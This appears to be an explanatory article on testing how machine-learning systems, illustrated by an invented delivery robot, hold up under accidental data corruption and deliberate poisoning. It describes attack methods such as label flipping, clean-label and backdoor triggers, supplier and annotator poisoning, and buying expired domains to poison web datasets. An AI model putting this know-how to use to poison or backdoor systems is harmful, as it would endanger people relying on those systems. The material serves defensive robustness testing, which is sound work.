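# Testing how machine learning for autonomous decisions holds up under poisoned and accidentally corrupted data

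## How corrupted data reaches a system that makes its own decisions

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples instead of hand-written rules. A learning algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's outputs closely match the examples, and engineers then use the model on new cases. This suits decisions whose rules nobody can fully write out, such as whether a shape at the edge of a camera image is a child about to step off the kerb. But the software depends on its examples, which can be wrong. A sensor may fail during recording, or someone may alter the files to change what the model learns. *Corruption* is any change that makes data differ from what a correct record would show, whatever the cause.

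An autonomous system acts on a model's outputs by itself. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines a robot's autonomy as its ability to perceive its environment and pursue its objectives without direct outside guidance, particularly from human operators. Its examples range from self-driving cars to small wheeled delivery robots.

### Training, testing and a delivery robot

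Suppose a company runs delivery robots on city pavements. (The company and its numbers are invented.) At first, human drivers steer the robots over a video link, and the company saves ten records a second. Each record holds a camera image, the distance to the nearest obstacle, the robot's speed, and the driver's command, which for simplicity is either "stop" or "continue". After about 28 hours of driving, the log contains one million records. The drivers made 2,000 stops of five seconds each, so 100,000 records carry the command "stop". The company now wants to replace the drivers with a model that decides when to stop.

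Real robots are close to making their own driving decisions. *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion* (2026) describes a food-delivery robot that learned to drive from recordings of remote human driving. Jones (2026) reported in *Coco’s new delivery robot is hitting the streets* that the manufacturer Coco Robotics was launching a robot that drives itself instead of relying on remote drivers.

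In *training*, the algorithm works through, say, 800,000 of the records. For each one, it compares the model's output with the driver's command and adjusts the model to reduce the *loss*, a number that measures how much the two differ. In *testing*, engineers run the trained model on the other 200,000 records and count how often it agrees with the driver. They keep those records out of training because a model can reproduce its training examples almost perfectly and still do badly on new ones.

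A *classifier* is a model that sorts inputs into fixed categories, for instance images into "person ahead" and "path clear". The category attached to a training example is its *label*. A *policy* is the learned rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. The robot's policy chooses between only two commands, so it has the same form as a classifier, with the driver's commands as its labels. But a wrong command moves the robot, while a wrong category from a classifier may sit in a spreadsheet until someone corrects it.

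The company could use the log for *behaviour cloning*, which trains a policy to copy the recorded commands. As Gammelli and colleagues describe it, the engineer collects demonstrations, chooses a form for the policy and a loss, and minimises that loss over the demonstrations. *Reinforcement learning* instead uses a *reward*, a number that rates each step. The robot might earn 1 point for each metre it travels and lose 1,000 for touching a pedestrian. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Such algorithms normally learn by trial and error, which would be dangerous on a crowded pavement, so *offline* reinforcement learning uses only recorded data. The log then has to include rewards, which can also be wrong. For *vision-language-action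 models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, the recorded instructions can be wrong too.

### From the pavement to the model

Corruption can enter before a company has recorded any data of its own. Robot builders often start from vision models that other people trained on huge collections of images and captions, according to a survey of robot learning (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, *Physical AI*, 2026). Some of those collections are lists of web addresses, so anyone who buys a lapsed address can change what people receive from it when they next download the collection. An attacker can in many cases buy enough control for effective poisoning for roughly $1,000, and sometimes for as little as $60, according to *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies at home and abroad.

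Data can next be corrupted during collection, when cameras fog up or distance sensors stick at one value. Gao and colleagues note that a robot's sensors measure at different rates, with different noise and delay, so even working equipment can match a reading to the wrong moment. An accurate record of a failure, such as a log of the delivery robot clipping a bollard, is not corrupt.

Even a small timestamp error can matter. Suppose the log pairs each image with the command from half a second earlier. The first five images of every stop are then labelled "continue", and the first five images after each stop are labelled "stop". That makes 20,000 wrong labels in a million, or 2%, but 10,000 of them fall on images that should be labelled "stop". Those 10,000 are a tenth of all such images, and they come from the moment when the driver decided to brake. Testing on the held-back part of the same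 log will not expose the fault because those records contain it too, so a policy that brakes on time scores lower than one that copies the mistake exactly, which scores 100%.

If the company buys recordings from outside, the supplier could also corrupt them. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026) considers a malicious supplier of remote-driving data who can alter only the video frames. The recordings must look safe, even to a buyer who watches every video, and must produce a safe policy if the buyer trains on them directly. The harm appears when the buyer first uses them to train a *world model*, a learned simulator, and then trains robots on the synthetic data it generates.

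People can corrupt the data during labelling. Some of the stops in the log happened because the video link dropped, and the company might pay annotators to find those and change the label to "continue". A tired annotator will sometimes mistakenly relabel a stop that the driver made for a pedestrian, and a dishonest one could deliberately relabel only the stops made for cyclists.

Some flaws in a log don't count as corruption but still end up in the policy. A driver who habitually brakes late produces accurate records of late braking. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that even perfect imitation of imperfect demonstrations can lead to poor performance, so repairing every sensor and clock would not fix this problem. Similarly, *From Imitation to Alignment* (2026), on sidewalk delivery robots, notes that training on data from a whole fleet helps a policy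 cope with new places but can make it less precise on any one robot, because cameras and mechanics vary slightly between robots. Each record is correct for the robot that made it, but it becomes corrupt if, for example, a mechanic remounts the camera and the log keeps the old calibration.

Once the robot is operating, the model stays fixed, but its inputs can go wrong. The NSA guidance mentions a data source that switches from miles to kilometres after training. If a software update made the delivery robot's distance readings arrive in feet instead of metres, a pedestrian 3 metres away would produce a reading of about 10, and a policy trained on metres would output "continue".

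### Accident or attack, in training or in operation

These cases differ in whether the corruption was deliberate and whether it reached the training data or the inputs of a trained model. Both differences affect how to test for them.

| | In the training data | In the inputs during operation |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental | The log pairs images with commands from half a second earlier | Mud covers part of the camera lens |
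| Deliberate | An annotator relabels stops for cyclists as "continue" | Someone puts up a printed board that makes the model output "continue" |

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the stage of learning as one of its main criteria for classifying attacks. In *data poisoning*, the attacker inserts or modifies training examples. In *evasion*, the attacker modifies the inputs to a deployed model. Mud on a camera lens affects one robot until someone wipes it off, whereas a flaw in the training data affects every robot that runs the model. To remove the flaw, the company has to find the bad records and retrain the model.

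Intent matters because an attacker can pick the records that do the most damage and take care that the result passes inspection. Nobody does either in an accident, though accidental errors may still skew the data, as the timestamp error does. An attacker can, for example, plant a *backdoor*, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026) prepared training sets for such an attack by adding one or three poisoned recordings to 320 clean ones.

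Deliberate poisoning and accidental corruption are hard to tell apart by their symptoms. The NSA guidance gives a rule of thumb that gradual change in a system's accuracy more likely comes from ordinary drift in the data, and abrupt, dramatic change more likely comes from an attacker. The guidance's own example of miles and kilometres doesn't fit this rule, because the change is abrupt but accidental. The rule would also miss an attacker who corrupts the data slowly, or a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet. A sudden drop in accuracy is therefore a good reason to investigate, but only weak evidence about who caused it.

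Guidance tends to treat the causes separately. NIST's report excludes failures that don't involve adversarial use, such as inaccuracy from design flaws, so a company that tested only against NIST's list of attacks could miss the timestamp error. The European Union's AI Act covers both causes, in separate paragraphs. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 4 requires "high-risk" systems, a category the Act defines, to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against attacks, including data poisoning and manipulated inputs. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025, updated October 2026), the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027, and in August 2028 for AI inside certain regulated products.

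### What autonomy adds

While a human driver watches the video link, a wrong "continue" from the model is only a suggestion, but without a driver the robot acts on it. The robot makes ten decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour, so a policy that is wrong once in 10,000 decisions makes an average of 3.6 errors an hour per robot.

Most of those errors would do no harm if they were scattered at random, because the next decision comes a tenth of a second later and can make up for them. According to Gammelli and colleagues, this loop between acting and observing lets a robot correct itself. Corrupted training data can prevent this correction by producing the same error many times in a row. A policy trained on the faulty log may output "continue" for half a second when it should brake, and may do so at every crossing.

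The loop can also make matters worse, because each action changes what the robot observes next, and a wrong action can take it somewhere the drivers never went. If the robot rolls half a metre past the kerb, the policy still has to output a command, but the log contains hardly any images from the roadway because the drivers stopped in time. The policy is less accurate in unfamiliar places, so another error is more likely, and that error may carry the robot further from anything in its training data. Gammelli and colleagues call the mismatch between training data and the situations a policy meets *covariate shift*, and regard it as one of the main obstacles to trusting cloned policies. *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion* tackles it by adding synthetic examples of recovery to the recorded driving, which helps only where the original recordings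 are sound.

Errors can also feed back more slowly, through retraining. Once the robots drive themselves, the company will probably save their logs and train the next model on them, so the first model's mistakes become the second model's examples. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn in use to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Gao and colleagues want a retrained model to pass validation before its release, but that check is of little use if the validation records come from the same logs.

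### What it means to call a system robust

*Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024) defines a deployed model as robust if variations of the input data, drawn from a specified domain of changes, do not push its performance below a permitted tolerance level. This refines the common definition that a model is robust if it keeps working when its data changes. The paper notes that robustness is hard to assess in practice under the common definition, which doesn't specify which changes the model has to withstand or how much performance it may lose. The right tolerance depends on the use. A model that supports clinical decisions should be allowed a much smaller drop in performance than a spam filter.

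Their definition concerns the inputs of a finished model. Carrying it over to training data takes one adjustment, because different training data produces a different model. The comparison is then between two models from the same learning method, one trained on the clean data and one on the corrupted data. Write P(clean) and P(corrupted) for their performance on the same uncorrupted test. The method is robust to a set of corruptions, with tolerance t, if

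P(clean) − P(corrupted) ≤ t

for every corruption in the set. What this describes is the learning method on a particular dataset, which is why nobody can read it off a single finished model.

Suppose the company stages 100 crossings at which the robot should stop. The robot stops at 99 when trained on a clean log, at 98 when 2% of the labels are wrong at random, and at 91 when 2% are wrong because of the timestamp error. If the company tolerates a loss of two stops, the method is robust to the random errors but not to the timestamp error. If it tolerates a loss of ten, the method is robust to both. Whether the robot is "robust to 2% corruption" therefore depends on the kind of corruption and on how many lost stops the company tolerates.

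A limit on the loss alone would pass a useless policy that stops at 60 out of 100 crossings with both clean and corrupted data, because its score doesn't drop. Ben Braiek and Khomh treat good performance on ordinary, unchanged data as a necessary condition for robustness. A company can enforce that by setting a minimum score, say 95 stops out of 100, alongside the maximum loss.

In *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, Awadid and Robert ask for a similar requirement for inputs during operation, set before any test starts. It states the maximum tolerable deviation in the model's behaviour at a given intensity of disturbance. If the model slightly exceeds that limit, their procedure allows the tester to reduce the disturbance until the model passes. This is a sensible way to find out how much disturbance a model can tolerate, provided the tester reports the reduced intensity with the result.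 For example, a robot that fails with mud over half its lens but passes with mud over a tenth of it has met a weaker requirement than the one the company set.

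## Choosing which corruptions to test

A learning method is robust only to particular corruptions, so the delivery company should write down which ones it will test before it starts. This test specification needs to state which records change, how they change and by how much. For a deliberate attack, it also needs to describe the attacker, because "poisoned data" could mean ten altered labels or a thousand invented recordings.

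Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, distinguishes accidents from attacks by how the examples are selected. Under noise, chance determines which examples can be corrupted as the data comes in, whereas a poisoning attacker chooses them, up to a fixed limit on changes.

### Label errors that occur by chance

In *random classification noise*, every label has the same probability η of being wrong, whatever the input and the correct label. With two categories, η has to stay below 1/2, because at 1/2 the labels would be no better than coin tosses. To simulate η = 2%, a tester runs a program that goes through the 800,000 training records and swaps each label between "stop" and "continue" with probability 2%. About 16,000 labels end up wrong, so the *corruption rate*, the share of training examples that are corrupted, is also about 2%.

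Only a tenth of the records are labeled "stop", so about 14,400 of those errors turn "continue" into "stop" and only 1,600 turn "stop" into "continue". Most of the errors would teach the robot to stop needlessly, while the company mainly worries about missed stops.

*Class-conditional noise* has a separate error rate for each correct label. The annotators who review only the stops, for example, can make mistakes in only one direction, so a tester might set the rate at 5% for "stop" and zero for "continue". The two rates normally have to add up to less than 1, according to Diochnos, though one may exceed 1/2. If 60% of true stops and 30% of true continues are mislabeled, 40% of true stops are labeled "stop" but only 30% of true continues are, so the label still carries some information.

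Errors can also depend on the input itself. An annotator will rarely miss a pedestrian in daylight but may well miss one in a dark coat at dusk. In *instance-dependent noise*, each input x has its own error probability η(x). *Massart noise* is instance-dependent noise in which η(x) ≤ η_b < 1/2 for every x, so the correct label is always more likely than the wrong one. Diochnos considers Massart noise more realistic than random noise because human experts find some cases harder than others. A tester can't measure η(x) for every possible image but can approximate it by dividing the log into a few groups, such as day and dusk, and estimating one error rate for each.

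### Why real faults are usually different

Real faults can differ greatly from all of these models. The delivery robot's half-second timestamp error, for example, makes 2% of its labels wrong. A tester could try to imitate it using class-conditional noise, with error rates of 10% for "stop" and about 1.1% for "continue". That gives the right number of errors of each type but scatters them, so about nine labels in ten would still be correct for any phase of braking, and the algorithm could learn the right rule from the majority. In the faulty log, the images from the first half second of a stop are mislabeled every time. That error rate exceeds Massart's ceiling, and recording more data with the same clock would not help.

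Sensor faults are often systematic too. Suppose a distance sensor reads half a metre too short. Random errors of that size would largely cancel out over thousands of records, but a constant offset does not. If the drivers braked 3 metres from an obstacle, the log shows 2.5 metres, and a robot with a correct sensor would brake half a metre too late. A robot with the same faulty sensor would brake on time, because its readings would match the log. The specification therefore has to include the state of the tested robot's sensors.

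Wrong units are another case. If the training log records distances in feet, a policy may learn to brake at a reading of about 10. On a robot that measures in metres, it will then brake about 10 metres away, which is too early. If the feet appear only in operation, the robot will brake too late.

Faults also cluster. A stuck sensor corrupts every record until someone notices, and a bad calibration affects every record from one robot. Corrupting records at random spreads the same number of errors over the whole log, where good neighbouring records can make up for them.

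Imitating the mechanism of a fault is usually better than just matching its error rate. The tester can write a short program that shifts timestamps or subtracts half a metre from a measurement, and apply it to all the data from particular days or robots. A test with random noise at the same corruption rate is also useful for comparison. If the policy copes with the random errors but fails with the systematic ones, the company knows that the pattern of the errors matters more than their number.

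### The standard recipe for recorded decisions

Labels are only one part of a log of decisions. In offline reinforcement learning, each record is a *transition* (s, a, r, s′): the state s that the system observed, the action a that it took, the reward r and the next state s′. Any of the four can be wrong. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, set out a recipe for corrupting each of them that later studies have reused. It has two settings, the corruption rate c and the *corruption scale* ε, which controls how far each value moves. From a dataset of N transitions, the tester picks c·N at random and replaces the state in each with

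ŝ = s + λ·std(s), with λ drawn uniformly from [−ε, ε].

Here std(s) is the standard deviation of the states across the whole dataset. A state usually consists of several numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, and each has its own standard deviation and its own draw of λ. Actions and next states follow the same formula:

â = a + λ·std(a) and ŝ′ = s′ + λ·std(s′).

For rewards, the tester instead discards the original value and draws a new one uniformly from [−30ε, 30ε]. Yang and colleagues chose the factor of 30 because the algorithms tended to withstand small random changes to rewards and failed under large ones. That choice makes sense for an experiment meant to separate strong algorithms from weak ones, but a company studying its own reward errors should start from the errors it finds.

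At ε = 1, the noise shifts a reading by at most one standard deviation, and by half of that on average, so the common description "noise of one standard deviation" overstates it a little. If the robot's distance readings have a standard deviation of 4 metres, a reading of 3 metres can become anything from −1 to 7 metres, even though a distance can't be negative.

The rate needs similar care when several elements are corrupted together, because the share of affected transitions can exceed c. In the mixed version of the recipe, the tester draws a new random set of c·N transitions for each of the four elements. At c = 10%, about 34% of the transitions then contain at least one corrupted element (1 − 0.9⁴).

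How the log stores states also affects what a corruption does. In a list of transitions, the same observation appears twice, as the next state of one record and the state of the following one, so the recipe can corrupt one copy without the other, as a database error might. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, store whole trajectories instead, so each state appears once and a wrong value affects both roles, which is closer to the effect of a faulty sensor.

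*Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) also applies the formula to new experience. The policy keeps learning while it acts, and the corruption enters when the system saves each step for later training. A delivery company that retrains on its robots' logs faces the same risk. He and colleagues also give the example of annotators who add incorrect trajectories to the training data of vision-language-action models, by accident or on purpose. The formula imitates this poorly, because a trajectory that is wrong from start to finish doesn't look like a correct one with some noisy values.

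For the delivery robot, the recipe fits the distance and speed readings reasonably well. It doesn't fit the commands, which are either "stop" or "continue", so corruption can only change one into the other. The recipe would run on camera images, but adding independent noise to every pixel produces grain, which doesn't look like fog or a smear of mud.

### Describing an attacker

For an attacker, the specification needs a goal, knowledge, access and a budget.

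NIST sorts attackers' goals into three groups: making the system unreliable in general (availability), making it produce particular wrong outputs (integrity), and extracting confidential information (privacy). The first two matter most for corrupted training data. The goal determines what the company has to measure. If only two of the company's 100 staged crossings involve a cyclist, a robot that never stops for cyclists loses only two stops and would pass a test that tolerates that loss.

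*Knowledge* ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows the training data and the model in full, to black-box, where the attacker knows little or nothing about either. Grey-box covers everything in between. For example, *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who knows the data and the model but not the defence. A company testing its own system can easily give a simulated attacker full knowledge, and NIST describes white-box attacks as a way to test against the worst case. But a failure in such a test may exaggerate the danger from an annotator who has never seen the model.

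*Access* is what the attacker can change. Some attackers can only flip labels. Others can alter the inputs but not the labels, which is called a *clean-label* attack. *SAGE* (2026) describes clean-label attacks as stealthier than label flipping, because they leave no flipped labels, which an inspection would immediately expose. The size of each change matters too. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) distinguishes an attacker who can move each data point only within a limit from one who can replace points arbitrarily. For a backdoor, the attacker also needs access while the system is operating, to put the trigger in front of the camera.

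A classic model of broad access is *malicious noise*. Each example is correct with probability 1 − η. Otherwise, an adversary may replace both its input and its label with anything, taking earlier examples into account. Learning methods can tolerate far less malicious noise than random label error. Diochnos classes it as noise despite the adversary, because chance determines which examples the adversary can change. If the adversary instead sees the finished dataset and chooses which examples to replace, the attack is poisoning.

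This distinction exposes a weakness in the adversarial version of Yang and colleagues' recipe. They first train a policy on clean data, along with a value function that estimates total future reward. For each selected transition, they then search up to ε standard deviations either way for the state with the lowest estimated value. They still select the transitions at random, though. Someone who could edit the delivery log would probably target the crossings, so this test may underestimate the harm such an attacker could do.

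The *budget* limits how much the attacker can change. It should include both the number of records and the size of each change, since an attacker can trade one for the other. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues point out that a victim who detects the attack may throw the training set away, so the attacker often does better by poisoning more points with smaller changes. For a system that is retrained, *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026 paper) adds the number of training rounds the attacker can reach. It also distinguishes attacks that shift the data in one direction from those that only spread it out.

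Some attackers don't control what reaches the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) considers one who can publish web pages but doesn't know which pages the developer will collect. A test of this kind of attack should use the number of poisoned items likely to reach the training data. If the attacker publishes 1,000 pages and the developer collects 5% of them, that number is 50.

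### A percentage or a count?

Percentages can make an attack look smaller than it is. *SAGE* cites work by Carlini and colleagues showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a web-scale dataset, by buying expired domains. The dataset has about 400 million entries, so the attacker could have poisoned about 40,000 of them. In the delivery robot's training data, 0.01% is 80 records, or eight seconds of driving.

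Most accidental corruption is naturally measured as a percentage of the data. A sensor that fails 2% of the time corrupts about 2% of the log, however long the log gets. Attackers are more often limited to a fixed number of changes, such as the recordings they can sell or the labels they can change in a shift. If the company doubles its log by adding its own recordings, a supplier's 30 poisoned recordings make up half the percentage they did before. They may be just as dangerous, because in experiments on language models, a near-constant number of poisoned documents could be enough for an attack to work, however large the training set.

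The amount of poisoned data does sometimes grow with the size of the dataset. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that attackers can realistically poison a large share of some datasets, because sensors often come from only a few suppliers and many devices have the same vulnerability. An attacker who can break into one of these devices can break into the rest with almost no extra effort.

It is safest to report both the number of poisoned records and the poisoning rate, with the unit. If the attacker adds records rather than changing existing ones, the total grows, so the rate is n_p/(n + n_p) for n_p poisoned records and n clean ones. For example, adding three poisoned recordings to 320 clean ones gives a rate of 3/323, or 0.9%. The specification should also give the rate within the group the attacker is targeting, which can be much higher than the rate for the whole log.

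### How severe the corruption should be

The range of corruption levels should start at zero for a clean baseline, cover what the company expects, and continue until the system fails or the corruption becomes too obvious to miss. For accidental corruption, an audit can supply the middle of the range. If a check of 500 randomly chosen labels finds ten errors, the estimated error rate is 2%, but with a sample that small the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to nearly 4%. Testing at 1%, 2% and 4% covers that uncertainty, and a further test at 10% shows how the system handles far more errors than expected.

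Published experiments tend to use much harsher settings. Xu and colleagues use a rate of 30% and a scale of 1 for their main results, and also try rates of 0, 10%, 30% and 50% and scales of 0, 1 and 2. These settings are useful for comparing algorithms, but they provide little information about a log with 2% of its labels wrong, because the rates that interest the company all lie between 0 and 10%.

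Every additional setting means training another model. A full grid of those rates and scales has twelve cells, but states or actions need only seven different datasets, because a rate or scale of zero leaves the data clean. Rewards need ten, because at a scale of zero the recipe still replaces each selected reward with 0. If that is still too many models to train, the company can vary the rate at the expected scale and the scale at the expected rate, then add one test with both at their highest.

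### A specification for the delivery robot

Suppose twenty robots contributed equally to the training data, which contains 1,600 stops, 160 of them for cyclists. Four annotators divide the stops among themselves for review, so each sees about 400, including 40 for cyclists. The company also plans to add 30 ten-second recordings from an outside supplier. Every trained policy is tested on a robot with correct sensors.

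| Accidental fault | Shifted timestamps | Distance sensor reads too short |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Each image gets an earlier command | The distance; images and commands stay correct |
| Where | The whole log, with wrong labels at the start and just after the end of each stop | Every record from the affected robots |
| Severity | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 second | 0.25, 0.5 and 1 metre (never below zero), on 1 or 4 robots |
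| Corruption rate | 0.4%, 0.8%, 2% and 4% of labels | 5% or 20% of distance readings |
| Random comparison | The same number of flips for each correct label, at random places | The same number of readings, with random shifts of the same average size |

| Attacker | Dishonest annotator | Dishonest supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The robot doesn't stop for cyclists | The robot doesn't stop for anyone carrying a bag with a certain pattern |
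| Knowledge | Sees the images, knows nothing about the model | Knows the type of model and has similar recordings, but not the company's log |
| Access | Can change "stop" to "continue" in a quarter of the stops | Can supply complete recordings that look normal to a reviewer, and can bring the bag to a crossing |
| Budget | 10, 20 or 40 stops (500, 1,000 or 2,000 records) | 1, 3, 10 or 30 recordings (100 to 3,000 records) |
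| Corruption rate | 0.06%, 0.13% or 0.25% | 0.01% to 0.37% |
| What to measure | Stops for cyclists, and separately for everyone else | Stops with the bag present, and separately without it |

The company can keep its earlier limits of at least 95 stops in 100 and at most two fewer stops than with clean data if it stages 100 crossings for each group it measures. The annotator's largest budget is 0.25% of the records, but it covers a quarter of all the stops for cyclists. The supplier's largest budget is everything the company plans to buy, so an order for 300 recordings would mean testing budgets of up to 300.

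## Running the test and measuring the loss

Once the company has written its specification, it can run the test. The steps are the same for any learning method:

1. Set aside test data that someone has checked, and never corrupt it or train on it.
2. Train the method on the original training data and measure its score on the test data. This is the clean baseline.
3. Copy the training data and corrupt the copy as the specification describes.
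4. Train a new model from scratch on the corrupted copy.
5. Measure the new model's score on the same test data.
6. Do this at every severity, then repeat the whole test with different random seeds.
7. Plot the score against the corruption rate, with one line for each method.

The new model has to start from scratch because a model already trained on clean records would keep some of what it learned, and the test would understate the loss. A *seed* is the number that starts a program's random number generator. It determines which records the program corrupts, and usually also the model's starting values and the order of the training data.

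With a log like the delivery robot's, the company should hold back whole drives for testing, not single records. Records a tenth of a second apart are almost identical, so a random split would put near-copies of the training images into the test data.

Le Baher, Lemaire and Trinquart (2020) ran a large test of this kind in *On the intrinsic robustness to noise of some leading classifiers*. They took 14 public datasets and ten learning methods, some of them variants of each other, split each dataset 25 ways and flipped training labels at 12 different rates, which meant training 42,000 models. They avoided scoring the models by plain accuracy because it can hide failures on rare cases. For example, a policy that always outputs "continue" agrees with the driver on 90% of the delivery log. One of their alternatives, *balanced accuracy*, averages the accuracy on each category and would give that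 policy 50%.

### Three classifiers and 8,000 images

In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) ran a small test. They used MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), two standard collections of small greyscale images with ten categories each. From each collection they took 8,000 images for training and 2,000 for testing.

The experiment compared three kinds of classifier. *Logistic regression* scores each category with a weighted sum of the pixels, using learned weights, and picks the category with the highest score. A *linear support vector machine* (SVM) also uses weighted sums but is trained to leave a wide margin between the categories. A *random forest* combines the votes of many decision trees, in this case 100, each trained on a different random sample of the data.

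They tested label flipping by picking 5, 10 or 20% of the training images at random and replacing each one's correct label with a random wrong one. Because both the images and the new labels were random, the test represents accidental corruption better than it represents an attack, which is what they call it. The table gives each classifier's accuracy after training on clean data and the percentage points it lost at each flipping rate.

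| Dataset | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Lost at 5% | Lost at 10% | Lost at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 90.05% | 2.40 | 4.15 | 7.05 |
| MNIST | Linear SVM | 84.00% | 2.75 | 3.55 | 4.95 |
| MNIST | Random forest | 94.75% | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Logistic regression | 82.95% | 1.90 | 3.20 | 5.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Linear SVM | 76.65% | 5.15 | 6.60 | 6.00 |
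| Fashion-MNIST | Random forest | 84.55% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

With 1,600 of the 8,000 MNIST labels wrong, logistic regression lost 7.05 points and the forest lost only 0.75. The forest probably lost less in part because its many trees average out scattered errors.

### From scores to a measure of loss

The *absolute drop* is P₀ − P_c, where P₀ is the clean score and P_c is the score at corruption rate c. The company's tolerance is a limit on this drop. The measure is easy to understand, but the same drop can matter a lot or very little. A fall from 99% to 97% triples the number of errors, while a fall from 60% to 58% increases it by only 5%.

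*Percentage degradation* divides the drop by the clean score:

100 × (P₀ − P_c) / P₀

With 20% of MNIST labels flipped, the accuracy loss is 7.8% for logistic regression and 0.8% for the forest. But the forest's errors rose by 14%, from 5.25% of the images to 6%, so anyone who quotes a percentage should say what it is a percentage of.

Sáez, Luengo and Herrera (2015) showed in *Evaluating the classifier behavior with noisy data considering performance and robustness* that this measure, like a limit on the loss alone, can make a bad classifier look good. A classifier whose accuracy happens to rise from 30% to 34% has a degradation of −13%, which looks better than the −5% of a classifier whose accuracy rises from 80% to 84%.

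Sáez and colleagues therefore proposed (100 − P_c)/P₀, with both scores in percent. Lower values are better, and a poor clean score counts against the classifier. They tried both measures on 32 datasets with 10% of the labels flipped. A decision-tree method beat an SVM on 23 of the datasets by percentage degradation, but each method won 16 by the new measure. However, if two methods both score 80% after training on corrupted data, the new measure oddly ranks the one that fell from 100% above the one that lost nothing. It is simpler to report the clean score and the drop side by side. *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees* (2025) does roughly this for label noise, in a chart with clean performance on one axis and the added error on another.

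The *area under the curve* condenses the whole plot into one number. Divided by the width of the range, it is the average score over that range. For MNIST labels between 0 and 20%, joining the measured points with straight lines gives 86.1% for logistic regression and 94.3% for the forest. Most of that gap was there before any corruption, so it helps to subtract each average from the clean score, which leaves average drops of 3.9 and 0.5 points. The range should match the rates the company expects, and even then a sudden collapse near its end barely changes the average. (In papers on classifiers, "AUC" usually refers to a different curve, which plots correct detections against false alarms.)

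The *worst case* is the lowest score across all the corruptions in the test. It suits safety decisions because a good result under one fault can't make up for a bad one under another. But it covers only the corruptions tested, and the lowest score tends to be low partly by chance. If 20 settings all had a true accuracy of 94%, the lowest of 20 scores on 2,000 test images each would be about 93% on average. In Khan and Abusaqer's results, the SVM's worst score on Fashion-MNIST came at 10% flipped labels instead of 20%, but the difference was only 12 images, which is too small to show that 10% is more harmful.

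### When accuracy stays the same

None of these measures would have detected Khan and Abusaqer's other attack, a backdoor. They put a trigger, a white 3 × 3-pixel square, in the bottom-right corner of some training images and relabelled those images as category 0 (the digit zero in MNIST, a T-shirt or top in Fashion-MNIST). The *attack success rate* is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wanted. To measure it, they added the square to test images from the other nine categories and counted how many the classifier put in category 0.

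| Dataset | Classifier | Success at 5% | Success at 10% | Success at 20% | Largest loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 98.56% | 98.89% | 98.84% | 0.25 points |
| MNIST | Linear SVM | 99.61% | 99.56% | 99.56% | 1.15 points |
| MNIST | Random forest | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.50 points |
| Fashion-MNIST | Logistic regression | 96.67% | 98.83% | 98.67% | 0.95 points |
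| Fashion-MNIST | Linear SVM | 99.28% | 99.50% | 99.39% | 3.30 points |
| Fashion-MNIST | Random forest | 99.22% | 100% | 100% | 0.70 points |

The backdoor worked on 96.7 to 100% of the images. Random wrong labels had hardly affected the forest, but the backdoor worked on 100% of the images in five of its six settings. On ordinary MNIST images, the forest trained with 5% poisoned data scored 94.80%, compared with 94.75% for the clean one, so the usual accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

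The attack worked almost every time even at the lowest poisoning rate, which meant 400 poisoned images, so the experiment doesn't show how few would have been enough. The delivery company needs to know this because a supplier might slip in one bad recording.

An attack success rate also needs a comparison with a clean model. Suppose a policy fails to stop for 90% of the people who carry the patterned bag. If a policy trained on clean data fails just as often, the bag hides people from the camera and the poisoning had no effect. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) argues that, for AI models in general, an attack that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models provides no evidence about which kind a tester has. Khan and Abusaqer give no success rate for their clean classifiers. The rate is probably very low for MNIST, because digits rarely reach the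 corner of the image. It is less certain for Fashion-MNIST, because clothes sometimes do.

Success rates from different studies are even harder to compare. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that such comparisons make sense only if the attackers' goals, the conditions and the scoring match. The number of attempts, for example, can easily differ between studies. An attack that works 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. Studies can also differ in which images they include. Khan and Abusaqer left out images that already belong to category 0. If they had included them, a classifier that ignored the square would have had a "success rate" of about 10%.

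### How much could be luck

A score on 2,000 test images is only an estimate, because another 2,000 images would give a slightly different result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the *standard error*, the typical size of that variation, when each answer is either right or wrong:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

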